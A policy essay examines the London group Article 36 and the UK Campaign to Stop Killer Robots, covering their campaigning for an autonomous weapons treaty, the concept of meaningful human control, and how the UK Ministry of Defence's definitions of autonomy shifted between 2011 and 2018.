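# Article 36, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the case for British support of an autonomous weapons treaty

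## The two organisations and how they campaign

Article 36 is a small non-profit organisation in London that works on weapons policy and law. It sits on the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the UK campaign), a coalition of British charities, peace groups and specialists. Since the early 2010s, both organisations have pressed British governments to support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Neither Conservative-led nor Labour governments have agreed. The latest international attempt, a conference in Geneva in November 2026, ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

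### Autonomous weapons, the law and the Geneva forum

An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after someone has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses much the same definition in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, gave the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee the example of a missile defence system in June 2023 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The system scans an area of sky by radar and fires when a radar signature matches its "target profile", a description in sensor terms of what an incoming missile looks like. A person chose to switch the system on in that place, but nobody chose the particular object it shot down or the moment it fired.

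Moyes does not want to ban that system, which he regards as under effective control. He was more worried by the HAROP, a loitering munition that can fly over an area for a long time, looking for anything that fits its target profile. Its user is less able to predict what it will hit when the area is larger, the flight longer or the profile more complicated. "Killer robots" is a slightly misleading name for the subject, because the definition includes defensive equipment already in service but excludes remotely piloted drones whose operators pick each target.

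International humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, governs conduct in armed conflict. Drone Wars' *Urge your MP to oppose Killer Robots*, a template letter for constituents, lists its main principles. Distinction requires attackers to separate civilians from fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. The law also bans indiscriminate attacks. Applying these rules requires judgement about a particular place and time, so weapons that use their own sensors to determine where and when to strike trouble lawyers.

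States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. *Launched*, by the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a member of the UK campaign, says the treaty's purpose is to ban or restrict inhumane weapons. CCW members decide by consensus, so one state can block the rest. In *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, Article 36 complained in September 2023 that Russia had used this rule to veto anything beyond a few more days of talks each year. The UN General Assembly, where every state has a seat, decides by majority vote.

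A binding treaty has legal force for the states that join it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be a new CCW protocol, which would need consensus, or a separate treaty that willing states negotiate among themselves, as they did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The UK joined both of those treaties. Much of the disagreement about forums is about this choice. A CCW protocol would keep the states with the strongest military interest in the negotiations, but any one of them could block it.

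### Article 36

The organisation takes its name from article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 provision that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Chengeta (2016), in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems the Subject of Article 36*, treats this review as a duty under customary law as well, which would extend it to states outside the protocol. Each state reviews its own weapons. In UNA-UK's *Summary of recent UK parliamentary engagement on autonomous weapons*, the UK campaign objects that the British reviews are not transparent.

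There is little evidence of when Article 36 was founded. The Org's *Richard Moyes*, a business directory entry, lists Moyes as in charge from February 2011, and the minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023) describe him as a co-founder. Article 36 is a not-for-profit company, and its staff page lists nine people, two of them consultants. Most of the nine work on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities. Only Moyes's entry lists autonomous weapons as current work, so a good deal of British argument about these weapons has come from very few people.

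In *Who we are*, Article 36 credits itself and its staff with a leading role in the treaties that ban cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), the Safe Schools Declaration of 2015, and a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. If The Org's founding date for Article 36 is roughly right, the credit for the cluster munitions treaty must belong to the staff. Moyes had been co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition, and Laura Boillot, the other director, had worked for it too. That experience made them likely to seek an alternative when a forum was blocked.

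The same page names past funders, including the AI company DeepMind, an arms control unit of the British government, and Austria's foreign ministry, whose diplomats have led the General Assembly work on autonomous weapons. Article 36 states that its work is independent of them. It does not say how much each gave, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work on autonomous weapons any of them paid for.

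Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, according to Boillot's *Killer Robots* (2013). It then co-founded the global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which formed in October 2012 and now has more than 300 member organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. The coalition launched publicly in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator, and called for a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban (Human Rights Watch, *Arms*, 2013). Article 36 also wanted the UK government to adopt a watertight policy of "meaningful human control" over every individual attack, as IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* reported from the launch. Article 36 uses the term to mean substantial human judgement and control.

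Its demand has since expanded to cover more weapons but become less strict. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Minor (2023) described the newer version to the Lords as a treaty covering every weapon that uses sensors and target profiles. The treaty would ban those that target people and those that nobody can adequately control, and regulate the rest.

Elizabeth Minor was an adviser at Article 36 for years and wrote much of its case to British politicians. After the 2024 election, *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* (Minor, 2024) urged the incoming Labour ministers to drop their predecessors' rhetoric against a treaty and support negotiations through the General Assembly. Minor moved to the global coalition as head of policy in August 2025. Moyes began in landmine clearance and bomb disposal, then moved to Landmine Action, a British campaign group. He also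 coordinated the global coalition after Human Rights Watch, through 2024.

In 2023, while coordinating a worldwide campaign for a treaty that the British government opposed, Moyes also sat on the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The two roles look awkward together, but neither side hid them. Minor stated both roles in the opening lines of her evidence that April, and the ministry's minutes for 15 September list Moyes at a meeting with its second permanent secretary and an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems.

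The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020) gives the panel the job of providing "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" but no power to make decisions. The seat therefore let Moyes put his views to senior officials, but it does not show that he approved of the ministry's policy or that the ministry adopted his. Members did criticise in public. For example, Drone Wars' *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) reports that one told peers that more should be done.

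Some caution is still needed, because a department can cite a critic's presence as a sign of openness whether or not it listens. The Ministry of Defence says the panel's expertise underpins its AI ethics principles, but its *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record panel members asking for more frequent meetings in December 2025. The ministry has since replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", according to Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), though Article 36's staff page still lists Moyes as a member of the old panel.

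### The UK campaign

The UK campaign is the British chapter of the global coalition. In its *Submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020), written for the government's review of foreign and defence policy, it described itself as a network of NGOs, tech experts and academics. Its steering committee then consisted of Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars, UNA-UK and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. UNA-UK hosts the coordinator, as it notes in *Open Letter*. The campaign also warned in its submission that individual members might not endorse every point, so a statement by the UK campaign does not automatically commit Amnesty or Article 36.

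The UK campaign and Article 36 want the same treaty, though. The 2020 submission called for outright bans on systems that target people or that no human can meaningfully control, and for obligations to keep meaningful human control over all others. Minor later proposed the same structure to the Lords on Article 36's behalf. The campaign seems to have taken some of the detail from Article 36. In 2019 Article 36 published a list of specific policy questions for governments, and by 2022 the UK campaign was recommending similar questions to parliamentarians, such as whether ministers would accept a weapon that picks out people by biometrics, or by perceived race or gender. When both bodies submit evidence to the same committee, a reader should not count them as two independent voices.

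Article 36 writes mainly for diplomats, officials and legislators, while the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also tries to reach universities, technology workers and investors.

### Parliament, ministers and the public

On 25 March 2015 an all-party parliamentary group arranged an hour-long meeting in Portcullis House between MPs, campaigners and the British delegation to that April's CCW talks. Article 36 wrote the briefing, *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on ‘lethal autonomous weapons systems’* (2015), and based it on the government's own statements. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, so Article 36 said they should explain the exceptions they admitted to, such as Phalanx, an automatic defensive system. It said they should also explain what a weapon may do after release, including whether it may pick which vehicles to strike when a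 commander has chosen a group of military vehicles to attack. Article 36 also argued that since Britain had renounced fully autonomous weapons itself, it should support a law to stop everyone else from building them.

This works well against a government that has made broad promises, for as long as the promises stay put.

In summer 2021 the UK campaign set up an informal cross-party group of parliamentarians. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names ten of them, five MPs and five peers, from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, along with the Bishop of Oxford and a non-affiliated peer. Members did not have to commit to a treaty or any other policy. They received briefings and invitations, and the campaign gained people who could table questions.

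UNA-UK's summary lists more than 20 parliamentary questions, 10 oral interventions and 3 events by the group over 2021 and 2022. In November 2021 Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have made the government review the implications of AI in weapons. He withdrew it after a debate in which members used the UK campaign's analysis to argue against the minister. The UK campaign also hoped for a special Lords inquiry, which took place in 2023. Three of the group's ten named members (Browne, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Hodgson) sat on the committee that ran it. The inquiry is probably the group's most tangible result, although the sources do not establish that the group caused it. The group did not change the government's position on a treaty, and written answers in 2022 repeated that existing law already provided a framework.

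The five steering committee members wrote to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, on 3 December 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference. In *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) they asked Britain to call for a binding treaty at the conference, and to pursue one with other states whatever the conference decided. They counted 69 states already in favour. They were also alarmed that the government, which used to declare that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, now spoke of "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that became formal policy the following June. They wanted the government to say plainly whether a human would always be in the loop when British forces decided to use lethal force.

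Although their letter alleges a retreat, they closed it by welcoming a "productive relationship" with officials and "significant overlaps in our objectives". That friendly ending fits with Moyes's seat on the ministry's panel, and with how these campaigners mostly treat officials, as people they might persuade.

The roundtable of 4 February 2025 followed the same approach with a new set of MPs. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, chaired it, and the speakers were Minor, Alexi Drew of the ICRC and Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's head of disarmament. According to UNA-UK's account, which the UK campaign wrote, Minor told the meeting that more than 130 states supported negotiations and urged Britain to join them. The campaign also stressed in the account that the treaty would not be an outright ban, a marked change from the language of 2013. Kmentt responded to the concern that a treaty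 without Russia and China would be pointless by arguing that waiting for them would only make regulation harder.

On 30 June 2025 a Labour MP asked in the Commons whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, replied that compliance with international humanitarian law was "absolutely essential", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. His answer commits Britain to obeying existing law but leaves open whether there should be new law. The MP then quoted the Strategic Defence Review, the government's new plan for the armed forces, which predicted that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards".

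The Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours raised the same line from the review at a Westminster roundtable at about that time, which the Stop Killer Robots campaign co-hosted. UNA-UK's report of the meeting puts support for treaty negotiations at over 120 states, so the campaigners' totals are best read as approximate. Andy Bailey, speaking for the UK campaign, warned about "Gospel" and "Lavender", systems that reportedly use personal data to score individuals for attack. The example is alarming, but software that scores people for a commander to strike does not itself apply force, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

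Article 36 took up that related problem in March 2026 in a post on AI-based targeting, listed on its home page. The global coalition, where Minor now led on policy, did most of the visible treaty work that year. In August it sent governments *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing urging them to mandate negotiations at the November conference. On 29 October a General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*.

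A petition titled *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons* opened on the UK Parliament's website on 16 October 2026. It calls on the UK to support a binding treaty and to ensure meaningful human control over every use of force. Its creator, Andy Bailey, has the same name as the UK campaign's speaker in 2025, but the petition mentions no organisation and is best treated as Bailey's own. By 4 November it had 212 signatures. A petition needs 10,000 to get a government response and 100,000 to be considered for debate in Parliament.

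## What meaningful human control requires

### From three requirements to four elements

The phrase in Bailey's petition goes back to April 2013, when Boillot called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in Article 36's critique of British policy. Others had already written about human control of weapons, including the US Department of Defense in a 2012 directive. But *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the full phrase. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate.

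Boillot objected that the ministers' promise of human control ruled out very little, since somebody always sets some limits on a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. She wanted three things instead. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a system has suggested a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. Planners and operators must be accountable for what happens.

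UNIDIR noted in 2014 that many people were already leaving out the words "over individual attacks". The words are important because, without them, a government could claim control over a weapon system on the grounds that its engineers designed and tested it well, even if nobody made a judgement about a particular attack.

By April 2016 Moyes had expanded the three requirements into four elements, in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for Article 36. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, filled in the detail for the same CCW meeting. The elements are:

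- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon responds as people expect, seldom fails, avoids catastrophe when it does fail, and works in a way its users can understand.
- **Accurate information for the user.** This covers the outcome the user wants, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
- **Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.** Someone activates the weapon while the information behind the decision still holds, and there is some way to stop it.
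- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Commanders answer for their attacks, and so do the organisations that build and maintain the weapon or supply the information.

The element about technology is the main addition, since the 2013 requirements all concerned people. The element about intervention is looser than the slogan suggests, because Roff and Moyes accepted that another system or process, rather than a person, might have to stop a weapon that works faster than humans can.

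### The argument for requiring it

Moyes starts from two premises, one of which is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. This is probably right as a claim about opinion, but alone it would rule out few weapons, because someone nearly always switches the weapon on.

The other, more important premise is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, describes someone who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. This person fires every shot without deciding anything. So there must be some human control and it must have some substance, which is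 all that Moyes means by "meaningful" at this stage.

The rest of the argument is that international humanitarian law places its duties on human beings. Additional Protocol I speaks of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Moyes takes this to mean people. A weapon that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying the principle of distinction. The commander has judged the attack lawful, based on the results they expect from that process.

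The protocol also ties these judgements to particular attacks. Attackers must aim at a specific military objective, assess the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and be able to cancel or suspend the attack if those circumstances change. Moyes infers that a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, or choose its own military objective. Roff and Moyes add that a general's approval of a whole campaign isn't enough, because the judgement should be made at the tactical level, where people can still foresee specific risks to civilians.

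Under the law, an attack may include several strikes on several objects, but no rule limits how far apart they can be or how long the attack can last. If a weapon can search a province for a day, a commander might describe the whole day as one attack and make the required legal judgement only once, in the morning, while knowing hardly anything about the places the weapon would strike. Weapons reviews wouldn't reliably catch the problem, because reviewers would be using the same overly broad definition of an attack.

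This is the strongest part of Article 36's case, since it doesn't depend on machines performing badly. It is still a prediction about how militaries will behave. Also, even if the law implies human judgement, it doesn't follow that a new rule is needed to say so. The Dutch government took this position in 2017, when it accepted meaningful human control but argued that the standard already followed from existing law. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) replied that states should make the principle explicit because autonomy threatens the legal categories that principle rests on.

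Horowitz and Scharre ask what an additional requirement would achieve if a future weapon could meet every existing rule. They suggest it might keep someone legally accountable, keep humans morally responsible, or prevent large-scale accidents. Moyes could add that whether the weapon meets every rule depends on how much its owner includes in a single attack.

### A worked example

A hypothetical drone carries small missiles and fires at anything on the ground whose heat signature resembles an armoured vehicle. On a short flight it searches 2 square kilometres for 15 minutes. On a long flight, with the same software, it searches 200 square kilometres for 10 hours. The long flight covers 100 times the area for 40 times as long, or 4,000 times as many square-kilometre-hours.

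If one civilian vehicle with a similar signature, such as a tractor or a bus, appeared every hour in each 50 square kilometres, the short flight would encounter 0.01 of them on average, or one in every hundred flights, and the long flight would encounter 40.

**Technology.** Moyes treats predictability mainly as a matter of how a weapon interacts with its surroundings. The two flights therefore differ, though a review of the drone alone would rate them the same because the hardware is identical. Engineers can test the drone for one stretch of open road, but they will find it much harder to test it for every farm, village and change of weather in 200 square kilometres.

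**Information.** Before the short flight, the commander can look at the whole area and perhaps see four armoured vehicles and no houses. Before the long flight, the commander can't know what is in every part of the area, let alone what will drive into it by evening. In reality, the commander probably wouldn't know the rate of tractors and buses either.

**Judgement and intervention.** On the short flight, the commander's decision is never more than 15 minutes old. By the tenth hour of the long flight, the enemy may have left, or the commander may no longer want the attack. A data link that reported each proposed target and let the commander call off the strike would help greatly, unless someone jammed it.

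**Accountability.** The same commander approves both flights. But if the drone hits a bus in the ninth hour, the commander can say with some justification that nobody could have foreseen that particular bus. The commander formally approved the flight, but there is little to hold them accountable for.

Of the two flights, only the short one looks acceptable. A flight covering 20 square kilometres for one hour is harder to judge. On the invented figures, the drone would encounter 0.4 civilian vehicles on average. The four elements give the commander questions to ask but don't settle whether that is too many. Article 36 acknowledges that its 2017 paper offers a set of tests without a clear line between sufficient and insufficient control. The tests also interact. A narrower target profile might justify a larger area, as might operating over open sea instead of a town, but nobody has established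 how much larger.

A time limit alone would be easy to evade. UNIDIR asked whether militaries would simply reactivate a weapon each time its period ran out. The commander could split the long flight into forty 15-minute periods and press "renew" for each one, with no more understanding of the situation than a person who pushes a button whenever a light bulb comes on.

States have nevertheless set such limits by treaty before. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* cites the Hague Convention of 1907, which required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The choice of one hour was arbitrary, but states agreed on it, and they could agree on numerical limits for drones too.

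### Three objections

The most common complaint is that "meaningful" is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude". Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as open to interpretation, and that whichever adjective states choose, they still have to work out what kind of control they require. He also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because it hadn't come from a state. UNIDIR doubted that a precise definition was necessary, since existing treaties use "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) saw a "constructive ambiguity" that helped states talk to each other, though they thought much of the content was still missing.

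Moyes is right about the word "meaningful", and a legal standard doesn't need a number. Boillot pointed out that proportionality has no fixed tipping point either, but armies have had decades to build training and practice around it. The case for a placeholder was stronger in 2016 than it is ten years later. Governments that disagree about the long flight can all still say that they favour meaningful control.

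Horowitz and Scharre also objected that strict definitions would condemn long-accepted weapons. They mainly criticized the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other specialists, which in 2014 demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of rapidly aborting any attack. People who used catapults had neither. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles without a human approving each shot.

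This objection mostly does not apply to Article 36. Horowitz and Scharre preferred its standard of "adequate" information, and their own proposal is close to Moyes's elements. It requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge that the action is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. But they leave open whether the control must apply to each individual attack, which is Article 36's central demand.

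Existing practice may also be a poor benchmark, because decades of military use don't establish that a system's operators have meaningful control over it. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq and killed their crews. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, examines the Patriot's friendly-fire cases alongside the destruction of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

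The hardest objection is that machines might obey the law better than soldiers. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Beldon 2015), a prize-winning essay by a Royal Air Force officer, argues that people commit war crimes out of fear, fatigue, hatred and ideology, and that engineers could build machines without those weaknesses. Beldon drew on evidence of how badly troops behave in combat, collected by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, but accepted that humans should make the decisions for now. In a new introduction in 2022, he pointed to Russian crimes in Ukraine, all committed by humans. Heller (2023) makes the related criticism that opponents of autonomous weapons idealise human soldiers as perceiving accurately and reasoning well.

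Article 36 published a reply to this sort of argument, *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, by the human rights scholar James Dawes (2022). Dawes contends that atrocities come mainly from systems that teach ordinary people to see others as inferior, through training, propaganda and institutions. Such systems also produce software, which can absorb their prejudices, as Amazon's hiring algorithm did when it marked down women. Dawes adds that autonomous weapons would extend the reach of whoever used them, including people who don't care about the law, and that reducing people to target profiles repeats the dehumanisation that comes before atrocities.

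The point about dehumanisation has little force against drones that target tanks rather than people. The point about prejudice shows that machines can go wrong, but not that they would do worse than frightened young soldiers. The best reply is Dawes's claim that most civilian suffering in war comes from accumulated collateral damage, mistakes and harm that armies have come to treat as normal, rather than from soldiers losing control of their emotions. Dawes gives no figures for this, but if it is true, using machines that feel no anger would prevent only a small part of that suffering.

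Beldon assumes a machine with an "unerring ability" to apply the law, which takes for granted most of what is in dispute. Still, campaigners would be unwise to rely on machines staying incompetent. AI has improved a great deal since 2022, when Beldon said it was developing more slowly than he had expected.

Moyes's legal argument holds however good the machines become. But if autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, Article 36 would have to argue either that human judgement is worth keeping even if more civilians die, or that people using the weapons with proper control would kill fewer still. The second answer is more attractive and may well be correct, but it is an empirical claim that nobody has tested.

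### Whether it can work in practice

*Filling the Empty Box*, a paper from the European Society of International Law, identifies two problems that states must solve before they can apply the concept of meaningful human control. They must ensure that human involvement is of good enough quality, and they must decide which powers belong only to human operators. A contributor to the ICRC's blog (2018) doubted that anyone could solve the first problem, arguing that the way people interact with machines limits their thinking, and that the more AI controls a weapon, the less room people have to act as moral agents.

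Machine learning makes this worse. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) reports Roff's conclusion that systems capable of learning are unacceptable because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. That argument is convincing for a weapon that keeps learning after testing, but less so for one whose software stays fixed after training, since engineers can at least test the version that will be used.

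Recent work has shifted from definitions to procedures. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a field manual in which UNIDIR sets out realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions about each. Delegates could work through some of the scenarios in four workshops during the CCW talks of August and September 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has studied procurement, the stage at which a military tells its suppliers how people and machines should interact. This is a sensible place to start, because a commander can't recall a drone in the ninth hour of its mission if the military didn't order a data link.

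The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) similarly calls for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", and for a limit that would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by noon, but a tank remains a military object. With that limit, the commander of the long flight would need to know less about what had changed since take-off, although the drone could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

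This suggests that militaries could apply meaningful human control through testing, purchasing rules and limits on targets, much as they apply other open-ended legal standards, although it does not set a threshold for the drone.

### How far states have adopted it

Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at the CCW's 2014 expert meeting and at least 27 in 2015. Most of them supported a requirement of meaningful human control or wanted to explore it, and at least 18 asked for more discussion. The United States and Israel preferred "appropriate human judgment". Israel held that a separate requirement was unnecessary because its designers and testers already built such judgement into weapons. "Control" is more demanding than "judgment" because it implies that a person can act on the judgement and perhaps reverse what the machine is doing.

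The CCW has since settled on a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in its expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a set of draft elements for a possible agreement. The phrase keeps Article 36's term "control" but replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate". Moyes had argued in 2016 that "meaningful" was better than "appropriate" because it was general and did not vary with context. The UK's standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", also leaves out "control".

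States don't agree on what the compromise means. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved it for the 2026 talks from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggests that it adds something to existing law. Türkiye took the opposite view in a United Nations transcript, saying that references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Another delegation, also in a United Nations transcript, wanted to keep "human control" so that courts could determine who was responsible for a war crime. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the global coalition Stop Killer Robots also linked human control to responsibility, but insisted on the word "meaningful".

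The paragraphs on the human role remained contentious almost to the end. On 3 September 2026 the chair kept them out of the open session and scheduled an informal discussion for that evening (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis for going further. The group then adopted its report by consensus, as a later United Nations (2026) transcript shows. That same week, campaigners and researchers held a side event in Geneva whose title referred to the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

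The phrase "meaningful human control" remains in use outside the text. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve such control. But that week's conference produced no negotiating mandate, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, so each government still decides for itself how much control is enough.

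## How the UK defines the problem, and the campaigners' criticisms

Britain's position has depended heavily on what the Ministry of Defence counts as an autonomous weapon. For most of the 2010s, the ministry's definition covered no existing weapon. It dropped that definition in 2022 and has since refused to adopt another.

The effect of each policy is easier to see with a hypothetical loitering munition that circles over an area for six hours, scanning for radar transmissions. When a signal matches its stored profile of an air defence radar, it dives on the transmitter and explodes. An officer picks the area and launches the munition, but nobody approves the radar it hits. It is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

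### The 2011 doctrine note

The ministry discussed weapons like this in a doctrine note on drones, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). The note describes a hypothetical drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who then authorises an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data, without a person's approval. It considered that "this would be entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles, and the attack met the rules of engagement.

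The note acknowledged that this condition would be hard to meet. It said that distinction and proportionality were likely to be particularly difficult for machines, and that a solution would probably require artificial intelligence, which most estimates put five to fifteen years away. It added that the ministry did not intend to develop systems without human intervention in the weapon's chain of command. But it still took the view that the law would let a machine make the legal assessment.

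Two years later a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In April 2013 Boillot compared his promise with the doctrine note and called British doctrine confused. She also thought the note's view of the law was naive. It treated proportionality as a hard problem that better software might solve, while she argued that the law depends on people who make moral judgements and are free to break the rules. Ministers had also declined to promise to tell Parliament before deploying an autonomous weapon.

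Boillot was quoting a discussion document. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, Shields explains that joint doctrine notes get less rigorous scrutiny than formal doctrine. The preface to the note Boillot quoted warned that it did not describe a consensus. Contradicting such a document is a smaller problem for a minister than contradicting settled policy.

Boillot also criticised a less famous passage, which said that some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and there was little else around. The passage cited data from two British missiles, Brimstone and ALARM. ALARM homed in on enemy radars and could hang from a parachute until one switched on, so it was not very different from the hypothetical munition. Boillot objected that the ministry gave no guidance on how specific the target indicators should be, or how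 confined the area. Campaigners were still asking for that guidance ten years later.

### Machines that understand "higher-level intent"

The 2011 note also contained the definition that caused most of the later trouble. It defined an automated system as one that follows pre-defined rules, however complex, in response to its sensors, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system, by contrast, is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The note stated that such a machine would be, in effect, self-aware, with a human level of understanding of its situation.

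The loitering munition falls far short of this because it only compares signals with a stored pattern. A commander's intent might be to protect a convoy until dusk. A machine that understood this would realise that a radar no longer mattered once the convoy had arrived or friendly troops had captured the radar.

Letting a weapon search a whole province for a week with a vague target profile would make it much more dangerous to civilians, but the UK would still class it as "automated" because it would be no closer to understanding a commander's intent. The definition permitted every real weapon because it was based on how intelligent a weapon was. Most of the campaigners' concerns were about how widely and how long a weapon could search and what it might mistake for a target.

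The munition was also outside the drone doctrine because the ministry did not count a device as an unmanned aircraft if its main purpose was to deliver a warhead and it was not meant to be recovered.

In April 2016, Article 36 complained in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* that this "narrow and futuristic" concept let Britain renounce autonomous weapons while developing systems that might lack the necessary human control. It pointed to Taranis, an experimental BAE Systems stealth drone whose tests included locating and engaging targets. The group asked the government to explain how human control worked for existing weapons and would work for new ones.

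The ministry replaced the note with formal doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), and kept the definition. It again promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons, and doubted that anyone could build them for many years, "if at all". But it now acknowledged that other countries used the terms differently, and that its own definitions were tied to its policy and its interpretation of international law. It repeated the 2011 passage about the searching drone but left out the "entirely legal" sentence.

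Boillot's criticism may have contributed to that cut, although omitting the sentence did not amount to retracting it. The ministry had noticed its critics, since it remarked in the new doctrine that "anti-drone" websites had quoted the old note. But it also said it had removed the old note's conceptual material in general, which would explain the missing sentence just as well.

The 2017 text set one fairly concrete requirement. On long missions in complicated surroundings, whoever was legally responsible would have to supervise throughout, which implied a two-way, though not necessarily continuous, data link to the aircraft. The requirement would help a great deal with the loitering munition, but the doctrine still excluded one-way weapons from its definition of an unmanned aircraft.

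In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, Article 36 welcomed the admission that definitions differed. Its main complaint was that the ministry still hadn't set a threshold of human control, and that computers could make targeting choices repeatedly without anyone claiming they "understood" their operator's intent.

### The 2018 concept note and the question of influence

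Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports that in April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries. The committee gave the government eight months to bring it into line. The ministry replied in a written answer on 1 May that it had no plans to change the definition.

On 18 May the ministry published *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018), a concept note on how soldiers and intelligent machines might work together. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) describes a short annex in which the ministry distinguished several uses of the word "autonomy". Even a simple mechanical device might be autonomous in a technical context, but in an ethical or legal context autonomy required agency, which no machine would have for the foreseeable future. The ministry thought the word was more useful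 as a relative term for how far a machine could accomplish a task by itself.

In this relative sense, the loitering munition has a lot of autonomy because it does all the searching and chooses the radar, although a person chooses the area. That description at least raises the right question of what the person must still do. The ministry did not answer that question in the annex, and it restated the old definition alongside.

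Article 36 wrote that the catalyst for this shift "has likely been persistent pressure from civil society and members of parliament", and gave most credit to the Lords committee. It conceded that the shift was subtle and that the ministry had not adopted a new definition.

"Likely" is too strong, at least for the committee. Its report came out 32 days before the concept note. Officials could have added a short annex in that time, but between those dates the ministry told Parliament that it planned no change, and it repeated this in June, as UNA-UK reports. The ministry had already conceded in 2017 that other countries used different definitions. Anyone writing about teams of soldiers and machines also needs to describe how they divide the work, whether or not campaigners complain.

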